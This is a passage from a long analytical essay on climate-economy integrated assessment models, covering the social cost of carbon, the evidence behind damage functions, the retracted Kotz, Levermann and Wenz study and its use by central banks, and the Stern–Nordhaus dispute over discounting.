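DICE-2023 kept the model's basic structure. Besides adding the new carbon cycle, Barrage and Nordhaus let policy control methane and most other greenhouse gases, whereas earlier versions covered only industrial carbon dioxide. They also almost doubled the damage coefficient and adjusted the discount rate for uncertain growth and the riskiness of climate investments.

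EPA went further and stopped using DICE, FUND and PAGE. Its 2023 estimate comes from four modules, which cover the economy and emissions, the climate, damage, and discounting, so that specialists in each field could supply the best available part. The first module projects population, income and emissions to 2300 and attaches probabilities to those projections. For damage, EPA used three alternative modules and averaged the results. One is a statistical summary of older studies, and the other two come from new models called GIVE and DSCIM.

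GIVE, the Greenhouse Gas Impact Value Estimator, is the model of Rennert and colleagues. It covers deaths from heat and cold, farming, energy use in buildings, and coasts, mostly country by country for 184 countries. Its users run it 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for economic growth, emissions, the climate's response and some of the damage. They discount the harm in year t by a factor that depends on how rich people have become in that run:

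discount factor = (cₜ/c₂₀₂₀)⁻ᵑ/(1 + ρ)ᵗ⁻²⁰²⁰

As in DICE, c is consumption per person. ρ is the yearly discount for the passing of time alone, and η has the same role as φ in DICE. The model discounts future harm less in runs where the economy stagnates. The mean SCC is $185, and 90% of the runs give a value between $44 and $413.

DSCIM, the Data-driven Spatial Climate Impact Model, comes from the Climate Impact Lab, a consortium of American universities and researchers. It divides the world into nearly 25,000 regions. Its builders use short-run changes in the weather to estimate how temperature affects deaths, energy use, working hours and harvests, and compare places with different climates and incomes to see how people adapt. To estimate the cost of adapting, they assume that people keep spending on protection until another dollar would bring less than a dollar of benefit. They then apply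 these estimates to local projections from 33 climate models, add up the damage across regions, and fit curves linking global damage to global temperature. These curves are much like the damage function in DICE, but are based on local data.

With a discount rate that starts at 2%, EPA's results for a tonne emitted in 2030 are as follows:

| Source of harm | DSCIM | GIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from heat and cold | $179 | $104 |
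| Energy | −$4 | $10 |
| Lost labour | $47 | not covered |
| Agriculture | $4 | $103 |
| Coasts | $3 | $2 |
| Total | $233 | $219 |

(The DSCIM entries add up to $229, slightly less than EPA's total.) The summary of older studies gives $238, so all three totals are within about 10% of each other. Barrage and Nordhaus stress that DICE and other models show similar agreement when they use the same discount rate. At 2%, DICE-2023 gives $176 for a tonne emitted in 2020, close to GIVE's $185.

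The two totals may be similar partly by luck, because the models differ so much in where the harm comes from. Damage to farming is nearly half the total in GIVE but almost nothing in DSCIM, where deaths and lost labour account for more of the harm. The small coastal figures in both models also depend on the optimistic assumption that people foresee sea-level rise perfectly and choose the cheapest mix of defence, retreat and doing nothing for each of thousands of stretches of coast.

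The modular design has a drawback, which EPA acknowledges. In DICE, damage slows growth and so lowers later emissions. In EPA's chain, results pass only forward from one module to the next, so even a century of damage doesn't change the projected economy or its emissions. The damage categories don't affect each other either. The chain doesn't represent farms and power stations competing for water in a drought, or harm spreading between countries through migration or broken supply chains. EPA got better modules by giving up some of the links between them. For the power-market rule, much of the danger lies in such links, between traders, investors and the grid.

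The reviewer Cropper called the new method "a huge advance" in EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023). The method has since lost much of its official standing because an executive order of January 2025 directed EPA to consider dropping the calculation from federal decisions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) explains.

### What the builders claim

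Barrage and Nordhaus value IAMs first for their consistency. Someone who forecasts rapid growth in DICE must accept the emissions that come with it or say how fast σ will fall. Separate forecasts by economists and climate scientists could easily contradict each other without anyone noticing.

A second claim is that the models bring assumptions into the open. Rennert and colleagues demonstrate this well, helped by GIVE's public code. They started from DICE-2016's estimate of $44 and replaced its components with their own, a few at a time. New climate and economic projections, with discounting at 3%, raised the SCC to $59. New damage functions raised it to $80. Cutting the discount rate to 2% raised it to $185, which accounts for about three-quarters of the total increase.

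IAMs also give different disciplines a common language. For deaths, GIVE needs only a short calculation:

harm = β × T × (deaths expected without warming) × (value of a statistical life)

Health researchers supply β, the proportional rise in deaths per degree. Climate scientists supply T, demographers supply the expected deaths, and economists supply the last term, the dollar value of a death. None of them needs to master the others' models. But converting deaths into dollars can hide a moral choice that health data can't settle. GIVE starts from the American value of about $10 million and scales it by income, so a death in a country with a tenth of American income per person counts a tenth as much.

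Pindyck accepts part of this case. He agrees that models help economists organise their thinking, and he calls the early work of Nordhaus and others valuable as a teaching device, but he objects to relying on the numbers. Barrage and Nordhaus answer complaints about oversimplification by arguing that no model should try to copy the world exactly, and that a simple one can clearly show the trade-off between consumption today and in the future. This is a good defence of using DICE to understand the problem, but a weaker defence of the $66, because a regulator who multiplies that figure by a million tonnes is relying on the number itself.

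## Where do damage functions come from, and how far can they be trusted?

DICE's price of $66 a tonne depends heavily on its damage function. For much of its history, the model multiplied output by

1/(1 + aT + bT²)

where T is warming and the modeller supplies a and b. In the 2008 version, a was in effect zero and b was 0.00239. Division keeps the loss below 100% however hot the world gets. DICE-2023 instead subtracts 0.003467T² from 1. The two forms give nearly the same answer while losses are small, but the newer one would wipe out the whole economy at 17 °C.

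The choice between division and subtraction can matter well before 17 °C. *Quantifying uncertainty about global and regional economic impacts of climate change* (2021) uses the division form with a coefficient of about 0.01, drawn from a survey of the literature, which gives a loss of 26.5% at 6 °C. Subtraction with the same coefficient would give 36%.

Modellers squared the temperature partly for convenience. Diaz and Moore (2017), in *Valuing Potential Climate Impacts*, call the form "simple, compact (if arbitrary)" and note that it suited the limited computing of early models. Modellers typically fit it to an estimate of the loss at a single level of warming, such as 3 °C, and the exponent then determines the loss at every other level. An estimate at 3 °C fits a square or a cube equally well, but the loss at 6 °C is four times as large as at 3 °C with a square and eight times as large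 with a cube.

Barrage and Nordhaus added three figures to get the 3.1% loss at 3 °C in DICE-2023. A survey of published studies supplied 1.6%, up from 1.2% in the 2016 version. A separate study of tipping points (abrupt, hard-to-reverse shifts such as the collapse of an ice sheet) supplied another 1%. The last 0.5% is the modellers' own allowance for whatever the studies left out. It has to cover a lot, because most of the studies omit extreme events, social unrest, biodiversity loss and ocean acidification. About half of the total comes from outside the main survey of evidence.

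The equation also assumes that damage depends only on how warm the world is, not on how fast it warmed, and that an economy twice as large suffers twice the damage. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) points out that the result changes greatly if the model values nature separately from ordinary goods. As people get richer in goods, they may be willing to pay more to keep a scarce forest, but DICE assumes that extra goods can make up for its loss.

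### Two curves that separate above 3 °C

Weitzman (2010), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, kept the 2008 DICE curve and added one steep term. He multiplied output by

1/(1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)⁶·⁷⁵⁴)

The first fraction is the DICE term in another form, since 1/20.46² is 0.00239. The two formulas give these losses:

| Warming | Loss with the DICE term alone | Loss with Weitzman's extra term |
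|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 50% |
| 12 °C | 26% | 99% |

Each doubling of warming multiplies the extra term by about 108, so the term is tiny at 3 °C but dominates at 6 °C. At 1.5 °C, roughly the warming so far, it removes less than a hundredth of one percent of output, a loss too small to detect in economic statistics. Even at 3 °C, the curves differ by less than one percentage point, while estimates of the loss at that temperature vary by much more.

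Weitzman based the steep term on assumptions rather than data. He decided that 6 °C should halve the value of consumption and that 12 °C should leave 1% of it, then solved for the numbers that would produce those results. Two studies gave him reason to assume severe losses. In one, 52 experts gave probabilities for five major tipping points, and their answers implied that about three of the five would occur at 6 °C or more. The other estimated that at 11 to 12 °C, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, about six hours outdoors could be fatal. These findings make a loss of 8% at 6 °C hard to believe, but they don't show that the loss would be 50% rather than 30% or 70%. Weitzman accepted this, writing that "all damage functions are made up", especially for extreme situations.

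He also limited his criticism to the use of the DICE curve for extreme warming. Nordhaus had fitted the curve to modest warming and did not project beyond 6 °C. When someone uses that curve, fitted at 2 or 3 °C, to judge a risk of 6 °C, it will make extreme warming look affordable almost regardless of the other assumptions. Estimating how likely such temperatures are is a separate and difficult problem.

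### Sums, surveys and weather

Modellers draw on three main kinds of evidence to set the curve at lower temperatures. In the oldest method, a modeller collects studies of sectors such as farming, coasts, health and energy, puts a money value on each effect and adds them up. The total can include deaths and other harm that has no market price, but it leaves out sectors that nobody has studied and harm that arises between sectors, as when a failed harvest leads to unrest. Some economists feed the sector estimates into a model of the whole economy, so that a loss in farming raises food prices elsewhere, but this doesn't fill the gaps in the original studies.

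Expert surveys can cover more, because an expert can take wars and tipping points into account without an equation for either. In 1994 Nordhaus asked economists and scientists how likely it was that 3 °C of warming by 2090 would reduce world output by at least a quarter. But no expert has seen a world 3 °C warmer, and the surveys gave no extra weight to people with a good record of prediction.

The newest large body of evidence comes from economists who follow the same countries or regions over decades and compare output in unusually hot years with output in ordinary ones. Comparing each place with itself removes lasting differences, such as good government or a long coastline, that would distort a comparison between Norway and Nigeria. But output statistics leave out most harm to health and nature, and no ice sheet collapsed in the years they cover. The effects of a hot year can also differ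 from those of a permanently hotter climate. Farmers can switch crops if the heat is permanent, which would make the weather-based estimate of damage too high. They can also pump groundwater through one drought but perhaps not through thirty, which would make it too low.

*New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*, a critique from the financial think tank Carbon Tracker, raises another problem, involving trade. Today a hot region can buy food from cooler ones, and the data include that benefit. When the whole planet is hotter, the regions supplying the food will be hotter too, so trade can't offset the damage in the same way.

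Averaging the published estimates has its own problems, because many of them aren't independent. Of the 13 studies in one regression Nordhaus published in 2013, five were his own and four came from the builders of the two main rival models. In *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, Nordhaus and Moffat (2017) tried to replicate the estimates in an earlier survey. They found many errors and couldn't reproduce some of the figures. They ended up with 36 usable estimates from 27 studies.

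Howard and Sterner (2017), in *Few and Not So Far Between*, tried to correct for this by searching more widely, dropping duplicates and adjusting for what each study covered, including whether it counted catastrophes and harm without a market price. Their damage estimates raised the SCC in DICE three- to fourfold, or four- to fivefold with catastrophes included. Barrage and Nordhaus take damages of 9% at 3 °C as a reasonable middle value from that work. Using that value in DICE-2023, they get an SCC for 2020 of $124, compared with $50 to $66 under the standard function.

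Howard and Sterner (2025) repeated the exercise with more data in *Methodology Matters*. At 3 °C of warming, they estimate a loss of 3.2% if warming doesn't slow growth and 9.2% if it does. Including catastrophes raises these figures to 12.5% and 18.5%. Weighting the possibilities by probability, they arrive at a best estimate between 7.1% and 12.6%, depending on how narrowly they define a catastrophe. Including catastrophes adds about nine percentage points and including growth effects adds six, so these two decisions about what belongs in the model change the estimate by more than the whole loss in DICE. More data of the same kind would not remove this structural uncertainty.

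*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) tests its results with a function that gives a lower loss, about 2.1% at 3 °C. That function had the highest likelihood of seven alternatives in the study it came from. Economists writing within about a year of each other thus used loss figures that differ by a factor of six for the same warming.

### A lower level or slower growth?

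Much of the spread comes from disagreement over whether an economy recovers from heat. Suppose a hot year cuts a country's output by 1%. If output returns to its old path once the heat passes, then after eighty hot years in a row the country is still only 1% poorer than it would have been. If the lost growth never comes back, each year's 1% adds to the last, and after eighty years the country is 55% poorer. Both accounts match the first year, so to tell them apart economists have to look for a rebound in later years, when many other things also affect output.

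DICE mostly assumes that warming lowers the level of output. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global Non-linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*, found evidence that it slows growth. They used records from 166 countries between 1960 and 2010 to relate each country's growth to its temperature that year, while allowing for shocks common to all countries and gradual trends in each. Growth peaked at an average temperature of about 13 °C and fell increasingly steeply above that. They projected that, without climate policy, warming would make the world about 23% poorer in 2100 than it would otherwise be and leave 77% of countries worse off.

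The same equation makes cold countries richer, and their gains compound without limit, while a hot country can lose at most everything it has. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) reports that by the 22nd century these gains grow to unreasonable values and outweigh catastrophic losses elsewhere, so the study had to bound the results to use the function. Tol (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the total economic impact of climate change*, objects to the whole approach because he considers a lasting effect of temperature on growth inconsistent with other research on climate damage. He finds it more plausible in principle that growth responds to a change in temperature and that the effect then fades.

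In *The GDP-Temperature Relationship*, Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021) tested 800 plausible versions of the equation relating GDP to temperature. They fitted each version to part of the record and checked how well it predicted the rest. Many did about equally well, including some in which temperature had no effect at all. Among the best performers, the versions in which temperature had a lasting effect on growth gave a 95% range for GDP in 2100 that ran from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. Those in which it affected only the level of GDP centred on losses of 1% to 3%. When the equations included temperatures from earlier years, the results looked more like an effect on the level of GDP than on its growth.

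This is strong evidence against relying on any single growth equation, but it doesn't show that the damage is small. An equation without temperature can predict next year's output well because temperature explains little of the year-to-year variation in fifty years of noisy data, even though a small yearly effect could add up to a large one over a century.

Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, think damage should be estimated from the average temperature of the whole planet, which most earlier work did not use. Regressions that compare countries within the same year cancel out anything that affects them all, including a warm spell over the oceans that brings storms and droughts to many places at once. Using the global average, they estimated that 1 °C of warming cuts world output by 12%, which gives an SCC above $1,000 a tonne. But the planet has only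 one average temperature a year, so about sixty years of records give about sixty observations, and oil shocks or financial crises that happen to fall in warm years could easily distort the result.

### Kotz, Levermann and Wenz

In April 2024 *Nature* published *The Economic Commitment of Climate Change* by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They used about forty years of data from more than 1,600 regions within countries, including rainfall and day-to-day temperature variation as well as average temperature. They also let the effects of a shock last for several years without becoming permanent, a compromise between the level and growth accounts. They concluded that warming would leave average income 19% lower within 26 years than it would otherwise be, whatever happened to emissions in the meantime. The yearly cost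 would reach $38 trillion by 2049.

According to Retraction Watch (2025), *Nature* published a critique by Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang in August 2025. The method gave a loss of 62% by 2100, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, and the critics traced the excess to anomalies in the economic data for Uzbekistan. When they left that country out, the result was close to the earlier estimates. A few extreme values can strongly affect a regression, and those values can come from faulty records for one small economy, even in a dataset that covers much of the world.

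A week later, Christof Schötz, who also works at PIK, published a second critique, which argued that the paper had understated its uncertainty by treating neighbouring regions as too independent. Such regions tend to boom and slump together, so twenty regions of one country going through the same recession provide much less evidence than twenty separate recessions would. According to Schötz, correcting for this made the paper's results statistically insignificant.

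The authors broadly accepted both points, corrected the data, changed parts of the method and posted a new version. *Recalibrating climate risk* reports that the new version put the loss by mid-century at 17%, with a range of 6% to 31%. The original range was 11% to 29%. The small change in the central figure doesn't show that the Uzbekistan error was harmless, because the authors revised the method and the data together. Schötz was still not satisfied. The main analysis allowed for links between regions up to 500 km apart, and he replied that distant regions in the same economic zone also move together. The authors had also run alternative analyses, including one that grouped regions by country as he had suggested.

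*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) accepts full responsibility for the original oversight and promises a new version for peer review.

PIK (2025) told Retraction Watch that three conclusions still hold: climate change does substantial economic harm, the harm exceeds the cost of ambitious emission cuts, and it falls hardest on poor countries that did little to cause it. Other research supports the first and third, and neither depends on a precise estimate of the damage. The second requires at least a rough estimate. The 2024 paper put damage by mid-century at about six times the cost of keeping warming to 2 °C, so even a loss of 6% would probably exceed that cost. If Schötz is right, however, this dataset alone can't rule out a much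 smaller loss, and the second conclusion would have to rest on other studies.

EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* offers some of that support. The institute, part of a French business school, made its own projections from different data, without the faulty Uzbek figures, and found losses of the same sign and order of magnitude. This is useful evidence that one bad dataset did not create the whole effect. But losses of the same order of magnitude can still imply SCCs that differ severalfold, and studies of past weather have most of the same gaps whatever data they use. The article also describes a third critique, which Hopper published in 2026 through the Bank Policy Institute, an American banking association. Hopper argues that the paper exaggerated the damage by adding up delayed effects over many years without letting them fade.

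### What the central banks did

By the time the critiques appeared, the estimate was already in use. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks and supervisors use to examine climate risk. In November 2024, less than seven months after *Nature* published the paper, NGFS (2024) adopted the paper's damage function for Phase V of its long-term scenarios. The network liked the function's wider range of climate variables and its middle course between temporary and permanent effects. According to Carbon Tracker, the new scenarios project losses of 15% of world output by 2050, and of 30% by 2100 with 3 °C of warming. The earlier figure for 3 °C in 2100 was 7–14%.

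When the critiques came out, NGFS told users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) issued a fuller statement asking users to consider the retraction when interpreting Phase V and stressing that the scenarios illustrate plausible paths and are not forecasts. Neither the short-term scenarios nor the long-term estimates of damage from acute events such as storms used the paper. Most figures on the cost of moving away from fossil fuels were also unaffected. The exception was a set of runs in which damage from warming fed back into the economy and changed the path of emissions, so a fault in the damage function could also alter their other results.

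The network did not put another damage function into Phase V. It promised an updated method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and set up an independent scientific committee to advise on them. In late October 2026, the NGFS publications list still showed no new long-term scenarios. EDHEC Climate Institute has fitted its own damage estimates, covering more than 3,400 regions in 191 economies, to the NGFS scenarios. Banks can use these estimates as a substitute, but the network has not endorsed them.

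The episode gives some support to the defenders of explicit models, because critics could remove one country from the data, rerun the analysis and find the fault. But they published their finding nine months after the central banks had adopted the function, and peer review at a leading journal had not caught the error. The result was three times the size of earlier ones, which was reason enough to check it before adopting the function.

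### How much of the function is still made up?

In 2015 Pindyck wrote that the DICE damage function was "made up out of thin air", with no theory or data behind it. He knew about the weather studies but thought they couldn't help, because they covered short periods and small temperature changes. Nobody has observed what happens to an economy in the 20 or 50 years after a rise of 5 °C.

The evidence has grown considerably since then. EPA's 2023 figures draw on local estimates of the harm from heat. Howard and Sterner have a larger set of independent studies to compare, and Barrage and Nordhaus cite published sources for most of their coefficient. For warming of up to about 3 °C, "thin air" is no longer a fair description. Most of the evidence points to a net loss for the world and larger losses in hot, poor countries.

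Estimates of the size of the loss at 3 °C differ by a factor of six, mainly because economists disagree about growth effects and catastrophes. Ten years of research has not settled either dispute. When the Grantham Research Institute at the London School of Economics introduced *Comprehensive national climate damage assessments framework applied to the UK* in September 2026, it called existing estimates "fragmented, incomplete and deeply uncertain".

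Pindyck's criticism still holds almost entirely above 4 °C, where Barrage and Nordhaus advise against relying on their curve. The curve also leaves out possible thresholds. More years of weather data should narrow the estimate at 2 °C, but would do little to settle whether 6 °C would cost the world 8% of its output or half of it.

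## How much of the result does the modeller choose?

A loss of $1 trillion in 100 years is worth about $226 billion today at a discount rate of 1.5%, $52 billion at 3% and $8 billion at 5%. Economists have seriously proposed rates near all three. So even with a perfect damage function, the same future loss could justify spending a great deal or very little to prevent it.

### Where the discount rate comes from

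Economists often build the rate from the Ramsey rule, which takes its name from Frank Ramsey, who published the theory behind it in 1928:

R = δ + ηg

R is the discount rate, and δ is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly reduction in the weight given to people's welfare simply because they live later. g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. η measures aversion to inequality and has the same role as φ in DICE. If growth continues, future people will be richer than we are, so a strong aversion to inequality is a reason to spend less on them, which lowers the SCC.

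Growth is a forecast that events will prove right or wrong, while time preference (δ) is harder to classify. Pindyck (2012), in *The Climate Policy Dilemma*, reports that the behaviour of investors and consumers points to a δ of 2% to 5%. But those people are mostly deciding when to spend their own money, whereas a government setting climate policy must decide how much to count the welfare of people not yet born. Some economists think it unethical to count their welfare for less than our own.

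Pindyck doubts that economics can settle the value of δ. He imagines John, who saves a tenth of his income for his future grandchildren's education, and Jane, who earns the same and spends it all, some of it on sports cars and expensive wine. Pindyck doesn't think economists have much to say about whether John is more ethical than Jane. He treats δ as a policy parameter that reflects the policymaker's values, and says it could be zero or even negative.

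η is also partly a matter of values. Studies of financial behaviour suggest a range from 1.5 to at least 4, but Pindyck thinks 1 to 3 might be reasonable for someone judging fairness between generations. If growth is 2% a year, moving η from 1 to 3 adds four percentage points to the discount rate. η measures aversion to risk as well, which makes it more valuable to prevent uncertain harm, but this effect is usually the weaker one unless η is above about 4.

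### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 Nicholas Stern, then head of the British government's economics service, published a review that called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus had long recommended modest cuts at first and sharper ones later. Stern set η at 1 and δ at 0.1%, which allows only for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus set η at 2 and δ at 1.5%. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives the resulting discount rates as 1.4% for Stern and 4.5% for Nordhaus. The $1 trillion loss is worth $249 billion today at Stern's rate and $12 billion at Nordhaus's.

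The two rates are 3.1 percentage points apart. Starting from Stern's figures, raising δ to Nordhaus's level adds 1.4 points, and raising η to his level adds another 1.3. The remaining 0.4 comes from a small difference in growth, which the formula implies is 1.3% a year for Stern and 1.5% for Nordhaus. So 2.7 of the 3.1 points come from the two terms that involve value judgements.

In *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006), Nordhaus argues that modellers cannot choose δ and η independently if the model is to match the return on capital that people actually earn. Suppose that return is 5.5% and growth is 2%. An η of 1 then requires a δ of 3.5%, an η of 2 requires 1.5%, and an η of 2.75 requires zero. A modeller can therefore treat all generations equally and still match the market return, but not with an η as low as Stern's.

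Nordhaus also objects that near-zero time preference gives too much weight to distant losses. In one of the review's more pessimistic scenarios, average losses were below 1% of world output in 2050, 2.9% in 2100 and 13.8% in 2200. The review expressed these as a 14.4% loss of consumption "now and forever", and further adjustments brought the figure to 20%. He then imagines scientists discovering a "wrinkle" in the climate that will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. By his calculation, Stern's method would justify paying 15% of a year's world consumption today, about $7 trillion, to remove it. The sum is so large because the losses never stop and, at a δ of 0.1%, welfare in 2200 still has about 82% of the weight of welfare now, compared with about 6% at a δ of 1.5%.

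The wrinkle example is a good argument against applying a tiny δ mechanically over an endless future. But it assumes we know that a loss will begin in 2200 and last forever, and much of our reluctance to pay may come from doubting that. The appeal to markets is also incomplete, because people born in 2200 can't trade in today's markets. Nordhaus acknowledges that other ethical positions are possible. One would require each generation to leave at least as much total capital as it inherited. Another would maximise the well-being of the poorest generation, which is probably ours, so we would consume much more now.

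### Does the choice of model matter?

Pindyck puts Nordhaus's estimate of the social cost of carbon at about $11 a tonne and Stern's at over $200. They used different models, DICE and PAGE, but in his view the discount rate explains most of the difference. Cutting emissions costs money now, while most of the benefit comes decades later, so the rate largely determines how large the benefit looks. Once people have agreed on a rate, he writes, "there is hardly any need for a model".

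*Integrated assessment of climate change* (Weyant 2014) reproduces figures from the US working group's 2013 runs that allow a check on this. The three models used the same paths for output, population and emissions, and the same distribution for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The table shows the SCC in 2005 dollars for a tonne emitted in 2015.

| Discount rate | FUND | DICE | PAGE |
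|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.70 | $11.00 | $20.20 |
| 4% | $6.90 | $18.60 | $34.40 |
| 3% | $17.30 | $31.40 | $58.60 |
| 2.5% | $30.40 | $48.10 | $85.30 |

Halving the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% roughly quadruples the SCC in DICE and PAGE. But the models also differ when the rate is the same. PAGE's SCC is more than three times FUND's at 3% and more than seven times FUND's at 5%. In the group's 2010 runs, FUND gave a slightly negative SCC at 5%, meaning that emitting another tonne had a small net benefit. Weyant attributes the differences between the models mainly to their damage functions.

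An earlier survey by the US National Research Council supports the same conclusion. In its rough estimates, reported by Metcalf and Stock (2017) in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, the level of damage and the discount rate each changed the SCC tenfold. With low damage, the SCC was $10 at a discount rate of 1.5% and $1 at 4.5%. With higher damage, it was $100 at 1.5% and $10 at 4.5%.

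Pindyck therefore overstates his case. The discount rate probably explains more of the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus than anything else, because their rates were so far apart. Once a government has narrowed the range to something like 2.5–5%, the choice of model matters about as much. Pindyck's earlier paper, *Climate Change Policy* (2013), also attributes the dispute to different inputs for abatement costs, warming and damage. *An Even Sterner Review* (Sterner and Persson, 2008) uses DICE to examine another factor, the rising relative value of goods that have no market price, such as a healthy environment. The modeller is no less free as a result, because these are also choices that affect the outcome.

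### Ten thousand runs of a guess

Modellers often handle uncertain inputs with Monte Carlo simulation, running the model many times with randomly drawn values, as in PAGE and GIVE. Pindyck argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because the modeller doesn't know which probability distributions to draw from and often doesn't know the right equation either. If both are chosen arbitrarily, the average of the runs is arbitrary too.

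Suppose a modeller believes that 3 °C of warming would cost between 1.5% and 4.5% of output, with every value in that range equally likely, and that damage grows with the square of the temperature. Ten thousand runs would put the loss at 6 °C at 12% on average, and never above 18%. If damage grows with the cube instead, the same draws give an average of 24%, which is outside the entire range of the first set. The first set looks thorough because it has so many runs, but it leaves out any uncertainty about the equation.

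Choosing the right equation isn't enough either. Pindyck's 2012 paper compares three probability distributions for warming by 2100, each with a mean of 3 °C and a standard deviation of 2.1 °C. The gamma distribution has a thin tail, the Fréchet distribution has a fatter one, and a distribution that the climate scientists Roe and Baker derived from a simple model of climate feedbacks has an extremely fat one. For each, Pindyck calculated what share of consumption people should be willing to give up to keep warming from exceeding 3 °C.

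The thin-tailed gamma gave the highest figure, and the Roe-Baker distribution gave a very low one. The two fat-tailed distributions put more probability between 1 °C and 4 °C than the gamma does, and less between 5 °C and 8 °C. They reach the same standard deviation by giving very small probabilities to extreme temperatures. In Pindyck's model, where 4 °C of warming costs only 3% of GDP in 2100, those extremes didn't add enough harm to compensate. (The Roe-Baker distribution has no finite mean or standard deviation, so he matched them over temperatures up to 50 °C.) Two modellers could therefore agree on the average and spread of future warming and still disagree widely about the value of preventing it.

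The US working group made such choices in its official calculation. As Metcalf and Stock describe it, the group combined three models, five scenarios for the economy and emissions, and 10,000 draws for the climate's response, for a total of 150,000 runs at each discount rate. The five scenarios represented different views of the most likely future, so they didn't cover the range of possible ones. The group gave every model and scenario equal weight. The average depended on which models the group included, and more random draws would not have shown which average to trust. In the 2013 runs above, leaving out FUND would have raised the average at a 3% discount rate from about $36 to $45, and leaving out PAGE would have lowered it to about $24.

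Still, Pindyck goes too far when he says we learn "nothing" from such simulations. Given his damage assumptions, his own test showed that the probability of 5–8 °C mattered more than the far tail, which few people would have guessed from the curves. Simulation can also handle a parameter properly when there is good evidence for it. But it is a poor substitute for that evidence, and the spread of its results measures only the uncertainty the modeller chose to put in.

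### The case for using the models anyway

Weyant attributes much of the uncertainty to incomplete scientific understanding rather than to any particular way of building models. If he is right, a government that abandons IAMs will know no more about what 5 °C of warming would do. It will still have to make the same choices about growth, damage and the claims of future people when it decides how much to spend on preventing that warming, but it will make them less openly.

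Leaving the number out is also a choice. In 2006 the US highway safety agency gave carbon no value in its fuel economy rules because estimates varied so much. Metcalf and Stock recount how a federal court rejected this in 2008 because the value was "certainly not zero". They compare several alternatives to the working group's method, including an expert panel, and argue that a panel barred from using IAMs would be harder to check and more exposed to political pressure. That is a sound objection to banning the models, but Pindyck doesn't propose a ban, and the experts in his alternative could consult IAMs. As he says, they would still need a discount rate, so his approach keeps the most disputed choice but moves it into a simpler calculation.

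Weyant's 2014 paper adds that the models have been useful even where their numbers are hard to defend. They helped identify which assumptions matter most and showed policymakers the value of broad participation and of cutting emissions where it is cheapest. These findings are mostly comparisons between policies, which can be correct even when the estimated size of the harm is badly wrong.

Economists also agree about discounting more than the famous dispute suggests. Drupp and colleagues surveyed over 200 academics who had published on the subject. Their recommended rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. But 92% of them would accept a rate somewhere between 1% and 3%, and more than three-quarters would accept 2%. The most common answer for pure time preference was zero, close to Stern's value, while the mean was 1.1%. Most didn't follow the simple Ramsey rule. Some wanted to allow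 for uncertain growth, which lowers the rate because uncertainty gives people reason to save more.

This is good evidence that 10% is an eccentric choice, and it gives a government a defensible starting point. Rates within the agreed range still produce very different results, since the $1 trillion loss is worth $370 billion today at 1% and $52 billion at 3%. A survey of economists also can't establish how much future people ought to count. Nesje, Freeman and colleagues included philosophers in an expert survey on the same subject, which at least widens the range of people whose values the answer reflects.

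IAMs still have critics. Stern and a co-author (2021) argue that the models rest on "flawed foundations", although Stern's own review had used one. But criticism of the models doesn't favour inaction. Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* objects that people cite Pindyck as a reason to throw out SCC estimates but ignore his conclusion. Pindyck compares climate policy to insurance against a catastrophe, and sees a case for starting a carbon tax at the official figure and adjusting it later.

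### Choosing the answer first

The growth rate, the return on capital and the damage at 3 °C are matters of fact, even if nobody knows them well, and better evidence should narrow the disagreement. How much weight to give a person born in 2100 and how much more a dollar matters to the poor than to the rich are questions of value. The market rate involves both fact and value. Economists can measure what investors earn, but whether that return should govern decisions between generations is an ethical question. Choosing which return to measure also requires judgement, because cutting emissions is like insurance in that it pays off most when the climate turns out badly. Metcalf and Stock argue that the appropriate market rate for such insurance is lower than the return on shares.

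Pindyck's most serious charge is that a modeller who already favours strict or lax policy can pick inputs to match. Publishing the inputs helps: Stern and Nordhaus both stated their discount rates, so critics could find the source of the disagreement within weeks and recalculate with other values. But readers still can't tell whether the modeller chose the rate before or after seeing the answer, or how many other versions went unpublished. Publication also works better for a famous number like δ than for an exponent in a damage function or the weights on three models. An AI developer seeking approval would have similar freedom. In the power-market rule example, cutting the weight of one theory from 5% to 1% turned a refusal into an approval.

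One safeguard is to have someone other than the modeller set the value terms before the runs begin. The British Treasury's guidance, for instance, already bases its discount rate on the Ramsey rule. Another safeguard, which Pindyck also favours, is to act on a result only if it holds across the reasonable range. A measure that costs $30 billion today and prevents the $1 trillion loss is worth buying at any rate from 1% to 3%. If it costs $100 billion, it is worth buying at 2% but not at 3%, so whoever sets the rate determines whether the measure is approved.

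## What happens when rare disasters dominate the calculation?

A discount rate divides a distant loss by a finite number, so it cannot reduce an infinite expected loss to a size that a government can weigh against the cost of prevention. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that standard economic assumptions lead to an infinite expected loss when people learn about the risk of catastrophe from limited data. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

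### From limited data to an infinite loss

Weitzman considers two dates, the present and one about two centuries away. C is consumption at the future date, after all damage from warming, as a multiple of consumption today. He works with its logarithm, y = ln C, which is 0 if consumption is the same as today and about −4.6 if it falls to a hundredth of today's level.

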